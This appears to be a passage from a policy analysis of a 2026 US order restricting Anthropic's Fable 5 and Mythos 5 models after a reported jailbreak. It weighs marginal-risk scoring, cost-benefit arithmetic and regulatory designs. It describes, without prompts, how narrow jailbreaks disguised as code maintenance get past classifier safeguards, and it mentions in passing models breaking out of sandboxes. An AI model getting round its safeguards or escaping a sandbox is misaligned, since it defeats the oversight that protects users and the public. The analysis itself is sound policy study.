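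The result can be circular. Suppose two hosted models can write the same exploit, and a jailbreak exists for each. A scorer assessing either jailbreak finds that the other model offers the same help, so the gain is zero. Both jailbreaks are scored CJS-0, although fixing both would take the exploit away from attackers.

The usual reply is that the baseline is accurate, because an attacker can use the careless company's model and punishing the careful company won't stop that. Punishment may even send legitimate customers to a product with weaker safeguards. This is a good argument against restricting the careful company's model, but a weak one for leaving a jailbreak unfixed. Fixing a jailbreak is usually much less of a burden than withdrawing a model, so it can be worthwhile even when the immediate benefit is small.

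The baseline could avoid this circularity by including only substitutes that nobody can correct, such as published software and open-weight models, and excluding hosted models, which their developers could still fix. SB 53 goes further and excludes all foundation models. Excluding only hosted models would not change the result for the Amazon finding, because the open-weight Kimi K2.7 reproduced both the vulnerabilities and the exploit demonstration. It would matter for a jailbreak whose results only the hosted models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could match.

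### Who does the scoring

The newsletter Resilient Cyber objects that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility, as a scale for software flaws would if software vendors ran it. It would prefer that an independent organization run the scale, such as OWASP, a nonprofit that sets security guidelines and is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author and a representative of Anthropic are both founding members of that project, so this move would reduce the companies' influence but not eliminate it.

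The rule that scores may be raised but not lowered offers some protection against a lenient developer, but it doesn't apply to the initial scores. The most important initial score is also the easiest for a developer to influence. A developer can end the assessment at zero by finding one weaker model that can reproduce the result. It can choose which models to compare, how hard to try with each, and whether to repeat the test on more difficult tasks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report complaints from outside researchers that AI companies dispute the severity of the jailbreaks they receive and decide alone how quickly to fix them.

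There is a reason to involve developers, since they can test their models with the safeguards off and they see attacks that outsiders don't. Rival companies drafting a scale together might catch rules that favour one of them, though they have less reason to object to rules that are lenient to all. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch by early 2027 a safety standards body without government oversight. That arrangement is unlikely to satisfy critics on this point.

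Giving the job to government would remove the developers' conflict of interest. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have federal agencies and national laboratories set hazard levels for AI models, much as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. These levels would rate how dangerous a model is, which is closer to absolute risk than to marginal risk. A government that relied on them alone could correctly rate a model as highly dangerous without knowing whether restricting it would hinder attackers. It would also need the kind of comparison that CNAS recommends, in which government testers run a reported jailbreak's tasks on other available models.

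## What restricting a single model can achieve

Critics of the June 2026 order judged Amazon's technique by the results it had already produced, while officials considered what it might produce. The order probably did more harm than good if the technique could do only what Amazon had shown, but it was a reasonable precaution if the technique could also draw out the model's strongest hacking abilities.

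### The argument against the order

Moussouris wrote for Luta Security in June that restricting these models harms defence while "doing nothing to impede attackers". Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 signatories by the Sunday after the order, and Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, put the number at roughly 100 a day later. Anthropic's own statement made several of the same points. The combined argument runs as follows:

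1. Other models can produce the same outputs.
2. Attackers who lose Fable 5 will use those models instead.
3. Defenders lose a tool they need.
4. The order therefore does net harm.

Testing the first premise requires comparing models on tasks of varying difficulty. Anthropic's replication on weaker models supports the premise for the outputs in Amazon's report. According to SC Media, the signatories went further and described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. That description is hard to reconcile with the large gaps between models on difficult cyber tasks, and it conflicts with Anthropic's statement on 30 June that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model.

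Stamos was more careful in an interview with Axios. He said that Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", which demonstrates that a flaw is real, seemed to have alarmed the White House. Only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. He also said that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs. So the premise can be true of Amazon's results even though Mythos 5 is much better than its rivals at harder work.

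The second premise needs evidence of what attackers did, such as providers' records of misuse or tools recovered after attacks. In July, Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that export controls do nothing to slow attackers who can use open-weight and foreign models, but she cited no data. Switching was easy, since anyone with an Anthropic account could use Opus 4.8 the same evening. But an attacker with a task that Opus 4.8 cannot do would have lost something by switching.

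There may also have been few attackers to displace. Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Anthropic said on the night of the order that nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result.

The best evidence for the third premise concerns Mythos. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, found that access to Mythos increased the amount of defensive information that firms produced, with no detectable fall in its quality. Vendors also took no longer to fix the flaws that people reported to them, so the extra findings did not create a backlog. Taking Mythos 5 away from these firms therefore probably hurt their defensive work.

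It is less clear how much losing Fable 5 hurt defenders. Its safeguards blocked so much security work that the open letter said they were a "source of humor" in the profession on launch day. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, which stayed available. Defenders mainly lost Fable 5's help with ordinary coding, but Moussouris considers fixing bugs and testing the fixes the most valuable thing a model can do for security.

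The larger loss thus came from the part of the order covering Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, argues that even a good reason for withdrawing Fable 5 would not have justified withdrawing Mythos 5 too. One possible reason is that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, according to a Semafor report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. According to thezvi, The Verge traced the suspicion to a brief incident some weeks earlier.

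The conclusion follows if the technique could do little more than Amazon demonstrated. The critics have evidence that weaker models matched Amazon's results, but it covers only the tasks Amazon chose, so it can't establish that the technique could do little more.

### The argument for the order

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's side on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he said a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He said the government asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" issued the order after Amodei refused. Sacks wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

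Sacks rejected Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor. He considered Mythos a cyberweapon, so he thought a bypass that let the public operate it had to be serious. On a later podcast, quoted by AsiaOne, he said Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks added that there was "some truth to it".

Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave a related reason in his letter to Anthropic. According to Reuters, he wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The bar on foreign nationals was also meant to take the models offline for everyone. When Amodei told Lutnick that evening that Anthropic could not keep the model available under these terms, Lutnick replied, "That's the point", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi.

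The officials were right that if every safeguard on Fable 5 failed, the public would have roughly the abilities of Mythos 5. Their inference from Amazon's small bypass to that larger failure is weaker.

thezvi, who rejects the argument in this case, describes its best version with an analogy. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the keeper should worry about the open cage, even though the bear has hurt nobody. Similarly, it would not matter that Amazon's researchers found only simple flaws if they had found a way to use the unrestricted model.

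But a single cage is a poor analogy for Fable 5's safeguards, because the classifiers judge each request and answer. They may allow a request to repair code but block a request to build an attack. The analogy fits a jailbreak that disables the safeguards entirely, but not one that works because the request looks like ordinary maintenance, which is how both Moussouris and Anthropic describe Amazon's technique.

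### How broad the technique would have to be

For the officials' argument to succeed, the technique would have to do more than reveal simple flaws:

- It would have to work on difficult, unknown flaws, or on requests to build serious exploits.
- It would have to keep working over the many steps of an attack, without Anthropic noticing and closing the account.
- The results would have to be better than what the attacker could get from Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or an open-weight model.

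The second condition is hard to meet. As the newsletter mtslive points out in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, careful wording may get one forbidden question past a classifier, but avoiding detection throughout a 32-step attack on a network is much harder. But the UK AI Security Institute extended its own jailbreak of Fable 5 to longer agentic work within days.

Anthropic said that before the launch, the US government, the UK institute, outside firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. This makes an easy universal jailbreak unlikely, but a much narrower technique could still help with one dangerous task, such as finding unknown flaws in browsers.

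### A formula for the benefit

The benefit of a restriction depends on how much worse off it leaves attackers, for how long, and what it costs defenders:

benefit = (*R* − *S*) × *t* − *D*

Here *R* is attackers' expected monthly gain from the restricted model, allowing for the chance that their jailbreaks fail, and *S* is their expected monthly gain from the best remaining substitute. *t* is the number of months the gap between the two lasts while the restriction is in force, and *D* is defenders' total loss over the restriction.

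The following invented figures compare a three-month restriction aimed at an easy task, such as finding simple flaws, with the same restriction aimed at a hard task, such as building a working browser exploit. They measure attackers' gains by the damage the attackers do.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' gain with the restricted model, per month (*R*) | $10 million | $12 million |
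| Attackers' gain with the best substitute, per month (*S*) | $9.8 million | $4 million |
| Gain denied to attackers over three months | $0.6 million | $24 million |
| Defenders' loss over three months (*D*) | $6 million | $6 million |
| Benefit of the restriction | −$5.4 million | $18 million |

The restriction does net harm for the easy task, where the substitute is nearly as good as the restricted model, and considerable good for the hard task, where the substitute is much worse. Attackers' gains from the restricted model are almost the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the substitute.

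A restriction can also do more harm than good if it lasts too long. Suppose a new open-weight model matches the restricted model on the hard task after one month. The restriction then denies attackers $8 million in total, while defenders keep losing $2 million a month. After three months, its net benefit is $2 million instead of $18 million, and after five months the restriction causes a net loss of $2 million. A government would therefore have to keep checking for substitutes and lift the restriction once they caught up.

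The gap also varies between attackers. mtslive argues that Mythos improves on weaker models much more for an amateur than for a hostile state, whose hundreds of hacking experts can do what a weaker model can't. If so, the order did least against the military intelligence services that Lutnick's letter named. A state might still gain a lot from running many more operations at once, and its experts are probably better than amateurs at finding broad jailbreaks. Nobody has published measurements of either effect.

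### Deciding before the breadth is known

On 12 June officials knew that the technique worked on easy tasks but, as far as public accounts show, they did not know whether it worked on hard ones. Let *p* be the probability that it worked on hard tasks. With the invented figures, a three-month restriction costs defenders $6 million. It denies attackers $0.6 million for certain and another $24 million with probability *p*. The expected benefit in millions of dollars is therefore 24*p* − 5.4, which is positive only if *p* is above 22.5%.

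How much a small bypass should raise *p* depends on how common small bypasses are. Suppose that before Amazon's report there was a 10% chance that Fable 5's safeguards had a broad weakness, and that if they did, researchers had a 95% chance of finding some bypass within days.

- If they would also have found one 80% of the time without a broad weakness, the discovery raises the probability of such a weakness from 10% to only 12%.
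- If they would have found one just 20% of the time without it, the probability rises to 35%.

The first figure is too low to justify the three-month restriction in the example, but the second is high enough. Anthropic wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, which suggests that the first figure is closer to the truth. But Fable 5's safeguards were unusually strong, so a bypass within days may have been more surprising than for another model.

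A short pause for testing can make sense even when a long restriction does not. If *p* is 12%, the three-month restriction has an expected benefit of −$2.5 million. If the government instead suspends the model for a week, tests the technique on hard tasks, and continues the restriction only if the technique works on them, the expected benefit is about $1.8 million. Defenders lose only $0.5 million if the technique is narrow, and the restriction stays in place if the technique is broad.

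This is the best defence of acting quickly on incomplete evidence, but it depends on someone running the test. Four or five days into the controls, thezvi proposed a way to do it. Testers would take valuable, unpatched code in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Some people would then use Amazon's technique on Fable 5 to attack the same code, without being told where to look, and others would try with the two weaker models. The government may have run a similar test in private. If it did, the results could have supported either side, but it has not released any.

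The dispute's outcome fits the narrow reading better. Anthropic trained a classifier against one technique, and the government withdrew the controls. That fix was adequate if the technique was the whole problem. If officials still believed that a small bypass revealed a general weakness in the guardrails around Mythos, blocking it would not have removed that weakness.

### Time for defenders to patch

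A restriction can be useful even if attackers get an equally good model later, because defenders can use the delay to fix vulnerable software. In August 2026, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* described a limited "defenders' window" before AI-enabled attacks become much more widespread and sophisticated. mtslive similarly argues that an unprotected release of Mythos in July would have been much less dangerous than one in February, because defenders had fixed so much by then.

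The delay helps only if defenders can work faster than attackers while it lasts. The June order initially took the strongest model away from both. For two weeks, Glasswing partners could not use Mythos 5 to look for flaws, and foreign partners had to wait longer. thezvi quoted Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, as saying that the restriction narrowed the window for defenders.

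From 26 to 30 June the arrangement suited this purpose better, because approved US organisations had Mythos 5 again while the public still could not use Fable 5. But the government still excluded many defenders. thezvi quotes press reports that Britain had asked for an exemption and that a US official called the idea "completely illogical". The controls therefore threatened to shut out the UK AI Security Institute, one of the main outside testers of Anthropic's safeguards.

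### Pressure on the developer

The order put Anthropic under strong pressure to fix the bypass. Both models were offline, and by the following Monday senior Anthropic technical staff were meeting Commerce officials in Washington, according to Reuters. In Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026), President Trump says of Amodei, "He responded to us very quickly, because you know it's tremendous liability". The new classifier was ready before the end of the month.

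It isn't clear that Anthropic needed an order to build a classifier. Anthropic's side disputes Sacks's account of a refusal, and a source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had not given it any details. Anthropic also wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence. A developer can't train a classifier against a technique nobody has fully described to it, so sending the report first might have produced the same fix sooner. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that the UK institute found in GPT-5.6 Sol without such an order.

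Pressure can also lead to a fix that does too much harm to defenders. The new classifier kept producing extra false alarms after the controls ended, and these count towards *D*, the defenders' loss. In July Moussouris wrote that every US developer was now under pressure to adopt oversensitive guardrails to avoid a similar order. She added that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos, so they would have to work with the weakened product.

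Later models may have reduced overblocking. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. The 55% figure covers more than the June classifier, so it does not show how much of the overblocking came from the order.

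The order may also have deterred other developers from releasing powerful models without the government's agreement. OpenAI accepted a limited release for GPT-5.6 Sol two weeks later, which is consistent with this. But deterrence works best when companies know what will trigger a penalty, and Anthropic says it had worked with the government on testing for weeks before the launch. Other companies could conclude that they should test their safeguards more thoroughly, or merely that they should stay on good terms with officials.

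### Effects on jailbreak reports and danger warnings

Researchers may be less willing to report a jailbreak if doing so could take a product away from millions of people. Amazon's financial ties to Anthropic gave it especially strong reasons to care about the result. Developers may also become reluctant to give outsiders the access needed to find jailbreaks. But a rival would have a new reason to take a minor finding straight to the government.

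Moussouris has seen export controls interfere with security reporting before. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added "intrusion software" to their control list. She writes for Luta Security that the broad wording also covered disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks, which threatened long delays for defenders. She and other US experts spent years negotiating exemptions. The June order did not restrict jailbreak reports in this way, so any effect on them would come through incentives rather than a legal barrier.

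There is no public count of jailbreak reports before and after June that would show such an effect. Anthropic opened its programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks and began setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, so reports might have increased even if some researchers had become more cautious.

The order may also discourage developers from publishing warnings about their own models. Anthropic told officials in April how dangerous Mythos could be, and Sacks later used that warning to justify treating the model as a weapon. Another company might respond by describing its next model less frankly. This would leave governments and defenders with less information and reward the developers that looked least carefully for dangers.

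OpenAI's experience suggests that making modest claims about a model's abilities gives a developer limited protection against restrictions. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold and was better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks. The White House still asked OpenAI to limit the release. Government testing reduces the incentive to understate a danger, because officials who can measure a model's abilities do not have to rely on the developer's description.

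### Whether the same standard would stop every release

Anthropic warned that the standard used against Fable 5 would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied it to the whole industry. This is true if the standard was that any narrow jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model. No developer has shown that its model is free of narrow jailbreaks, and the UK institute had found a universal jailbreak, which is much worse, in every system it had tested.

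But the government may instead have been applying the capability threshold that an official described to Axios. A rule covering only models at the level of Mythos would have stopped few releases in June 2026, though it would affect more as other developers caught up. Anthropic also argued that its safeguards made Fable 5 about as risky as models already on the market. If that was right, the strength of the underlying model was a poor reason to treat Fable 5 differently.

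The government's later decisions were more lenient than Anthropic had feared. The administration approved a broad release of GPT-5.6 Sol within two weeks of the limited one, although the UK institute's universal cyber jailbreaks of that model were more serious than Amazon's result. Fable 5 also came back without being expected to resist every future jailbreak. By December, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released newer models. The strict standard would have stopped these releases, so the government evidently did not apply it to them.

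### What the 19 days changed

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses Fable 5's 19-day absence as a natural experiment, although it studies programmers, not attackers or defenders. It compares two groups who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool: those who lost Fable 5 and those who had worked with Opus 4.8 throughout. If Fable 5 had made people more productive, the first group's output should have dropped when the model became unavailable and recovered when it returned.

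The study found that users of Fable 5 did not get more done, even though it had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, against 69.2% for Opus 4.8. The study's design is fairly strong because any other cause would have to affect only Fable 5's users, starting on 12 June and ending on 1 July. However, people had used Fable 5 for only about three days before they lost it, so they had little time to change how they worked. A count of code changes would also not show whether one model detected a security flaw that the other missed.

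The Glasswing study suggests that defending firms found fewer flaws when they lost Mythos 5, but it measures the effect of gaining access. Losing the model for two weeks may not have had an equal and opposite effect, because firms could work through the flaws they had already found or search with another model. No published study measures how many vulnerabilities went unfound or unpatched because of the order.

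There is also no public evidence that the order prevented an attack, or that attackers switched to other models. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November began in September, long after the controls had ended. Anthropic could provide better evidence by searching its own records for accounts that tried to misuse Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June, then checking whether they made the same requests to Opus 4.8 and how often they succeeded. This check would still miss anyone who moved to another company's model or to a private copy of an open-weight one.

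Some of the order's effects may outlast the shutdown. In a Verge interview quoted by thezvi, Stamos said that companies now saw political risk in depending on an American developer, so they were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States and setting up open-weight models. He was campaigning against the order at the time and gave no figures. If many companies did this, the order moved some legitimate customers to models that the US government has less power to restrict.

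## Rules aimed at capabilities, products, developers or safeguards

The June order named two products. A government can instead write a rule about a dangerous capability, about the companies that build AI models, or about the safeguards a model must have. These rules cover different models, as the crossword example shows:

| Target | Example of a rule | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Elm's developer must withdraw Elm | Elm |
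| Capability | Any model able to solve the expert crossword needs a licence | Elm and Oak |
| Developer | Any company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI must admit inspectors | All models from those companies, strong or weak |
| Safeguards | A model must refuse to solve the daily crossword, even with the clues disguised | Elm, Birch and Cedar, which fail the test |

The capability rule covers Oak, whose safeguards work, but not Cedar, which solves Tuesday's puzzle for anyone who asks. The safeguard rule covers Cedar and Birch but not Oak, even though Birch can't solve the puzzle.

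### Capability: the June executive order and a hazard scale

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process that assesses models' cyber capabilities and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Federal agencies also had until 1 August to design a framework for developers to work with the government before a release, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Officials can vet a model for up to 30 days, AsiaOne reports.

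Developers can decline to take part. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models. Commerce then used export law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form", but developers had a strong reason to take part after 12 June.

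The White House announced its evaluation framework in August but chose not to publish it, according to *AISN #79*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

The November 2026 proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would give federal agencies six months to publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with the safeguards each level requires. Government examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they already do at large banks, with full access to test whether a model's safeguards match its level. The rule would thus cover models based on their capabilities and require their developers to provide safeguards.

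### Developers: size and spending

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies instead of individual models. The rules would cover a company based on a feature of its business, such as how much it spends on AI research and development. Their main reason is that many risks depend on how the company operates, including how it protects its research secrets and how it uses models it hasn't released. Testing one finished model would miss these risks. A spending threshold would also exempt small developers, even one that trains an unusually capable model.

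Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, which would base its rules partly on the developer. Duties would vary with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

An earlier draft of the bill used only revenue to decide which companies to cover. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, this would have let a well-funded laboratory with no revenue train frontier models without any obligations under the bill. The bill now applies its basic duties to any developer as soon as its training run crosses a compute threshold. For the heavier duties, it also counts a company's spending on AI development, regardless of how the company accounts for it. The top tier contains roughly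 five companies.

Anthropic proposed a similar mixture on 10 June, the day after it released Fable 5. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. They would let the government block or delay deployments that posed catastrophic risks. Two days after the proposal, the government stopped one of Anthropic's deployments, although no such law was in place.

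### Safeguards: FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards together with its security leaderboard in July. The standard defines the attacks a frontier model should withstand. Version 1.0 covers a base set of popular jailbreak techniques and systematic ways of combining them. Other developers already run defences against all of these attacks, so a company can't easily argue that meeting the standard is impossible.

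*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* stresses that a model can pass the standard and still be insecure. Failing is more informative because it means attackers can break the model with techniques its competitors already block. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services, use it to decide which models need the most testing, or refer to it in international talks.

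A list of known techniques may encourage developers to block those techniques and little else. In Franco's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 resisted fixed disguises far better than attacks that software refined for each request. FAR.AI plans to raise the standard as methods change, which should reduce this problem. But the standard contains only defences that someone already uses, so it can't require more than the best developers have achieved.

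### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Many laws and bills use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a substitute for measuring what it can do. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and nobody has to agree on a test of dangerous ability. A common approximation for language models is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters the model uses to process each token (a word or part of a word), and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations with 15 trillion tokens of data and about 1.2 × 10²⁵ with 20 trillion.

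The EU AI Act sets its threshold between those two figures, at 10²⁵ operations used in training. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Models with such capabilities face the Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as subject to the same duties.

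California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 Senate bill that uses the same compute threshold and would bar anyone from deploying a covered system without complying with an Energy Department testing programme.

Compute becomes a worse guide to capability as training methods improve. Suppose that the compute needed to reach a certain level of hacking ability falls by two-thirds each year, and that the first model to reach it takes 10²⁶ operations:

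| Years later | Operations needed for the same ability | Above California's line? | Above the EU's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | At the line | Yes |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | No | Barely |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

Distillation can speed up the fall in training compute needed for a given capability, because someone else has already paid to train the teacher model. Developers can also improve results by having a model reason for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to its training compute. Legislators could lower the compute threshold in response, but the rules would then cover many models that pose no danger.

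Compute also contains no information about safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have the same training compute but different safeguards.

The threshold works better for choosing which models to test. The EU's law comes close to this because the Commission can add models the threshold misses and remove models it wrongly includes. SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

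### Three cases under each rule

The table shows which models each kind of rule would cover in three cases: a jailbreak that also works on rivals' models, an output that older models produce without a jailbreak, and an open-weight model that reaches the restricted model's capability six months later.

| Target | Jailbreak works on rivals too | Older models give the output freely | Open-weight model catches up |
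|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Only the named model | Only the named model | None, without a new order |
| Capability | Every model above the threshold | None, if the threshold is high | The new model, if the government can stop its release |
| Developer | Every large developer's models | Large developers' old and new models | The new model, if its developer is large and within reach |
| Safeguards | Every hosted model that fails the test | Those that fail, if the standard prohibits the output | The developer's own service, not private copies |

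Suppose researchers find a role-play prompt that gets models from three companies to help with cyberattacks. An order against one model would still let attackers use the other two. A capability rule would cover all three if they are strong enough, but the executive order's framework provides for a review before release, so it would not catch a jailbreak that someone finds a week after launch. A developer rule could require each company to report the jailbreak, and the regulator could warn the others. This would depend on how the rule defines an incident, because a law that requires reports only of serious harm may not cover a jailbreak that researchers found before anyone misused it.

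A safeguard standard suits this case best. Its administrators can add the prompt to the test, and all three companies then have to block it. No one has to decide which model is the most dangerous. The rule also covers weak models that could do little harm even when jailbroken, but blocking one prompt costs their developers much less than withdrawing a product.

In the second case, the product order does the least good. Anthropic described the Amazon finding as an example of this case, and the order removed Fable 5 while Opus 4.8 stayed on sale. A capability threshold set at the level of Mythos would not cover the output, which is reasonable if the output adds little to what attackers already have. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover Claude Haiku 4.5 and probably most models that write code. The developer rule would let a regulator examine Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 together, since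 Anthropic makes both, but it would not cover an equivalent model from a company outside its scope.

A safeguard standard could make matters worse here if it prohibited the output without anyone having checked whether that output was harmful. Nearly every programming assistant would fail a standard that required models to refuse "fix this code". If the output is harmless, none of the models should be restricted.

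The open-weight model is the hardest case for all four kinds of rule. Six months is within the range of estimates for how far open models lag in cyber ability, so a government should expect this case to arise. A capability rule could stop a developer within the government's jurisdiction before it publishes the model. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 shortly before its planned release, but neither could prevent a Chinese company from publishing it. A developer rule would also reach only companies within the jurisdiction, and it would miss a small company that had distilled a larger company's model.

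Testers can check an open-weight model against a safeguard standard, but users can then remove the safeguards. A standard could instead require safeguards that survive further training. No developer has shown that it can build these for a highly capable model, so the requirement would in practice ban the open release of such models.

No rule can recall copies of an open-weight model after publication, so an error in testing matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. This is a reason to set a lower capability threshold for open release, even though it would restrict legitimate uses of open models.

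### The case for naming products

A government can act quickly when its rule names a product. Anthropic took both models offline less than five hours after it received the letter. The Senate bill S. 2938, by contrast, would give the Energy Department 90 days to establish its testing programme and almost a year to send Congress a plan for a permanent one. A government can't wait that long if testers discover that a public model can run devastating attacks for anyone.

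A rule aimed at a product is also simpler to enforce, because officials can see whether the product is still on sale, whereas they need access and expertise to determine whether a model exceeds a capability threshold. They can act on measurements of an existing model without predicting what next year's models will do. Mythos 5 led its rivals on hard cyber tests, so concern about that model in particular had a factual basis.

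The main difficulty is that officials can choose a target without applying the same test to its competitors. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, complained in a statement quoted by AsiaOne that the administration was "deciding company by company" who could use the newest models. When officials issue an order without published criteria, other developers also have little idea how to avoid one.

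Legislators could keep orders fast and make them less arbitrary by setting the conditions for them in advance. Anthropic's draft bill from October does this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The bill would let the government act only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage was at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. Under such a law, officials would have had to argue in June that Amazon's technique could lead to harm on that scale.

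Giving one agency the sole power to act would spare developers conflicting orders. It would also leave nobody else to act if Commerce, which issued the disputed June letter, misjudged a threat.

### The case for capability rules

In its June announcement, Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applies "equally across frontier model developers". A capability rule can provide this, because two models that do equally well on a dangerous task face the same requirements whoever makes them. It also covers the strongest substitutes, so an attacker can't switch to an equally capable model that the rule leaves out. Officials also don't have to write a new order for each successor model.

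Rules aimed at capabilities depend on the tests used to measure them. The government has some reason to keep its cyber benchmark classified. A public benchmark could guide attackers towards the most useful abilities, and developers might train a model to look safe on it. But companies can't plan for a threshold they can't see, and outsiders can't check whether the government applies it equally. Officials could publish the method, the threshold and the results while keeping the individual tasks secret. Independent testers with security clearance could then check samples of the work.

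People may still dispute a public test. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares an attacker's path to causing harm to a ladder with some rungs already in place. The model adds rungs, but how close the attacker then gets to causing harm depends on the skills and equipment they started with. The same model can therefore pose very different risks in the hands of a novice, a trained expert or a state, and anyone setting a capability threshold has to decide which of these attackers to base it on.

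Some of the necessary tests don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on proposed federal rules, lists evaluation methods for severe risks, metrics for loss of control and a supply of certified assessors among what is missing. By its estimate, these will take several years to build. If a law requires the tests before they are ready, regulators may have to rely on whatever tests developers already use, which would in effect let developers set their own thresholds.

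### Defensive work and the Wassenaar precedent

Governments have tried before to control hacking tools based on what they do. The 2013 Wassenaar controls defined "intrusion software" as software that evades monitoring or defeats a device's protections, and that either extracts data or changes how a program runs so that it carries out instructions from outside. Many exploits fit this definition, including those that defenders write to prove a flaw is real.

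The controls applied to the tools and technical knowledge for producing and operating such software, not to the software itself. They still affected defenders, because researchers share technical knowledge when they report a flaw to a company abroad. The US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, but security companies and researchers objected, and the department did not bring it into force. Wassenaar's members agreed to exempt vulnerability disclosure and incident response in 2017, and the revised US rule took effect in 2022.

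On Luta Security's site, Moussouris compared the June order with these controls, but the comparison is at least as strong an argument against carelessly written capability rules. A rule for any model "able to write working exploits" would cover the models that defenders most need. It would also cover every new model with that ability, whereas the June order affected only two models.

The Wassenaar exemptions depend on the purpose of an exchange, which a company reporting a flaw can usually explain. But a classifier that receives only the words "fix this code" can't tell who owns the code. Regulators could instead allow vetted users more access than the public, as Project Glasswing does. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends wider use of "Know Your Customer" checks, in which a provider verifies who its customers are. These measures would protect defensive work better than a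 rule about outputs alone. However, small firms and independent researchers may struggle to qualify, and attackers can buy access from resellers.

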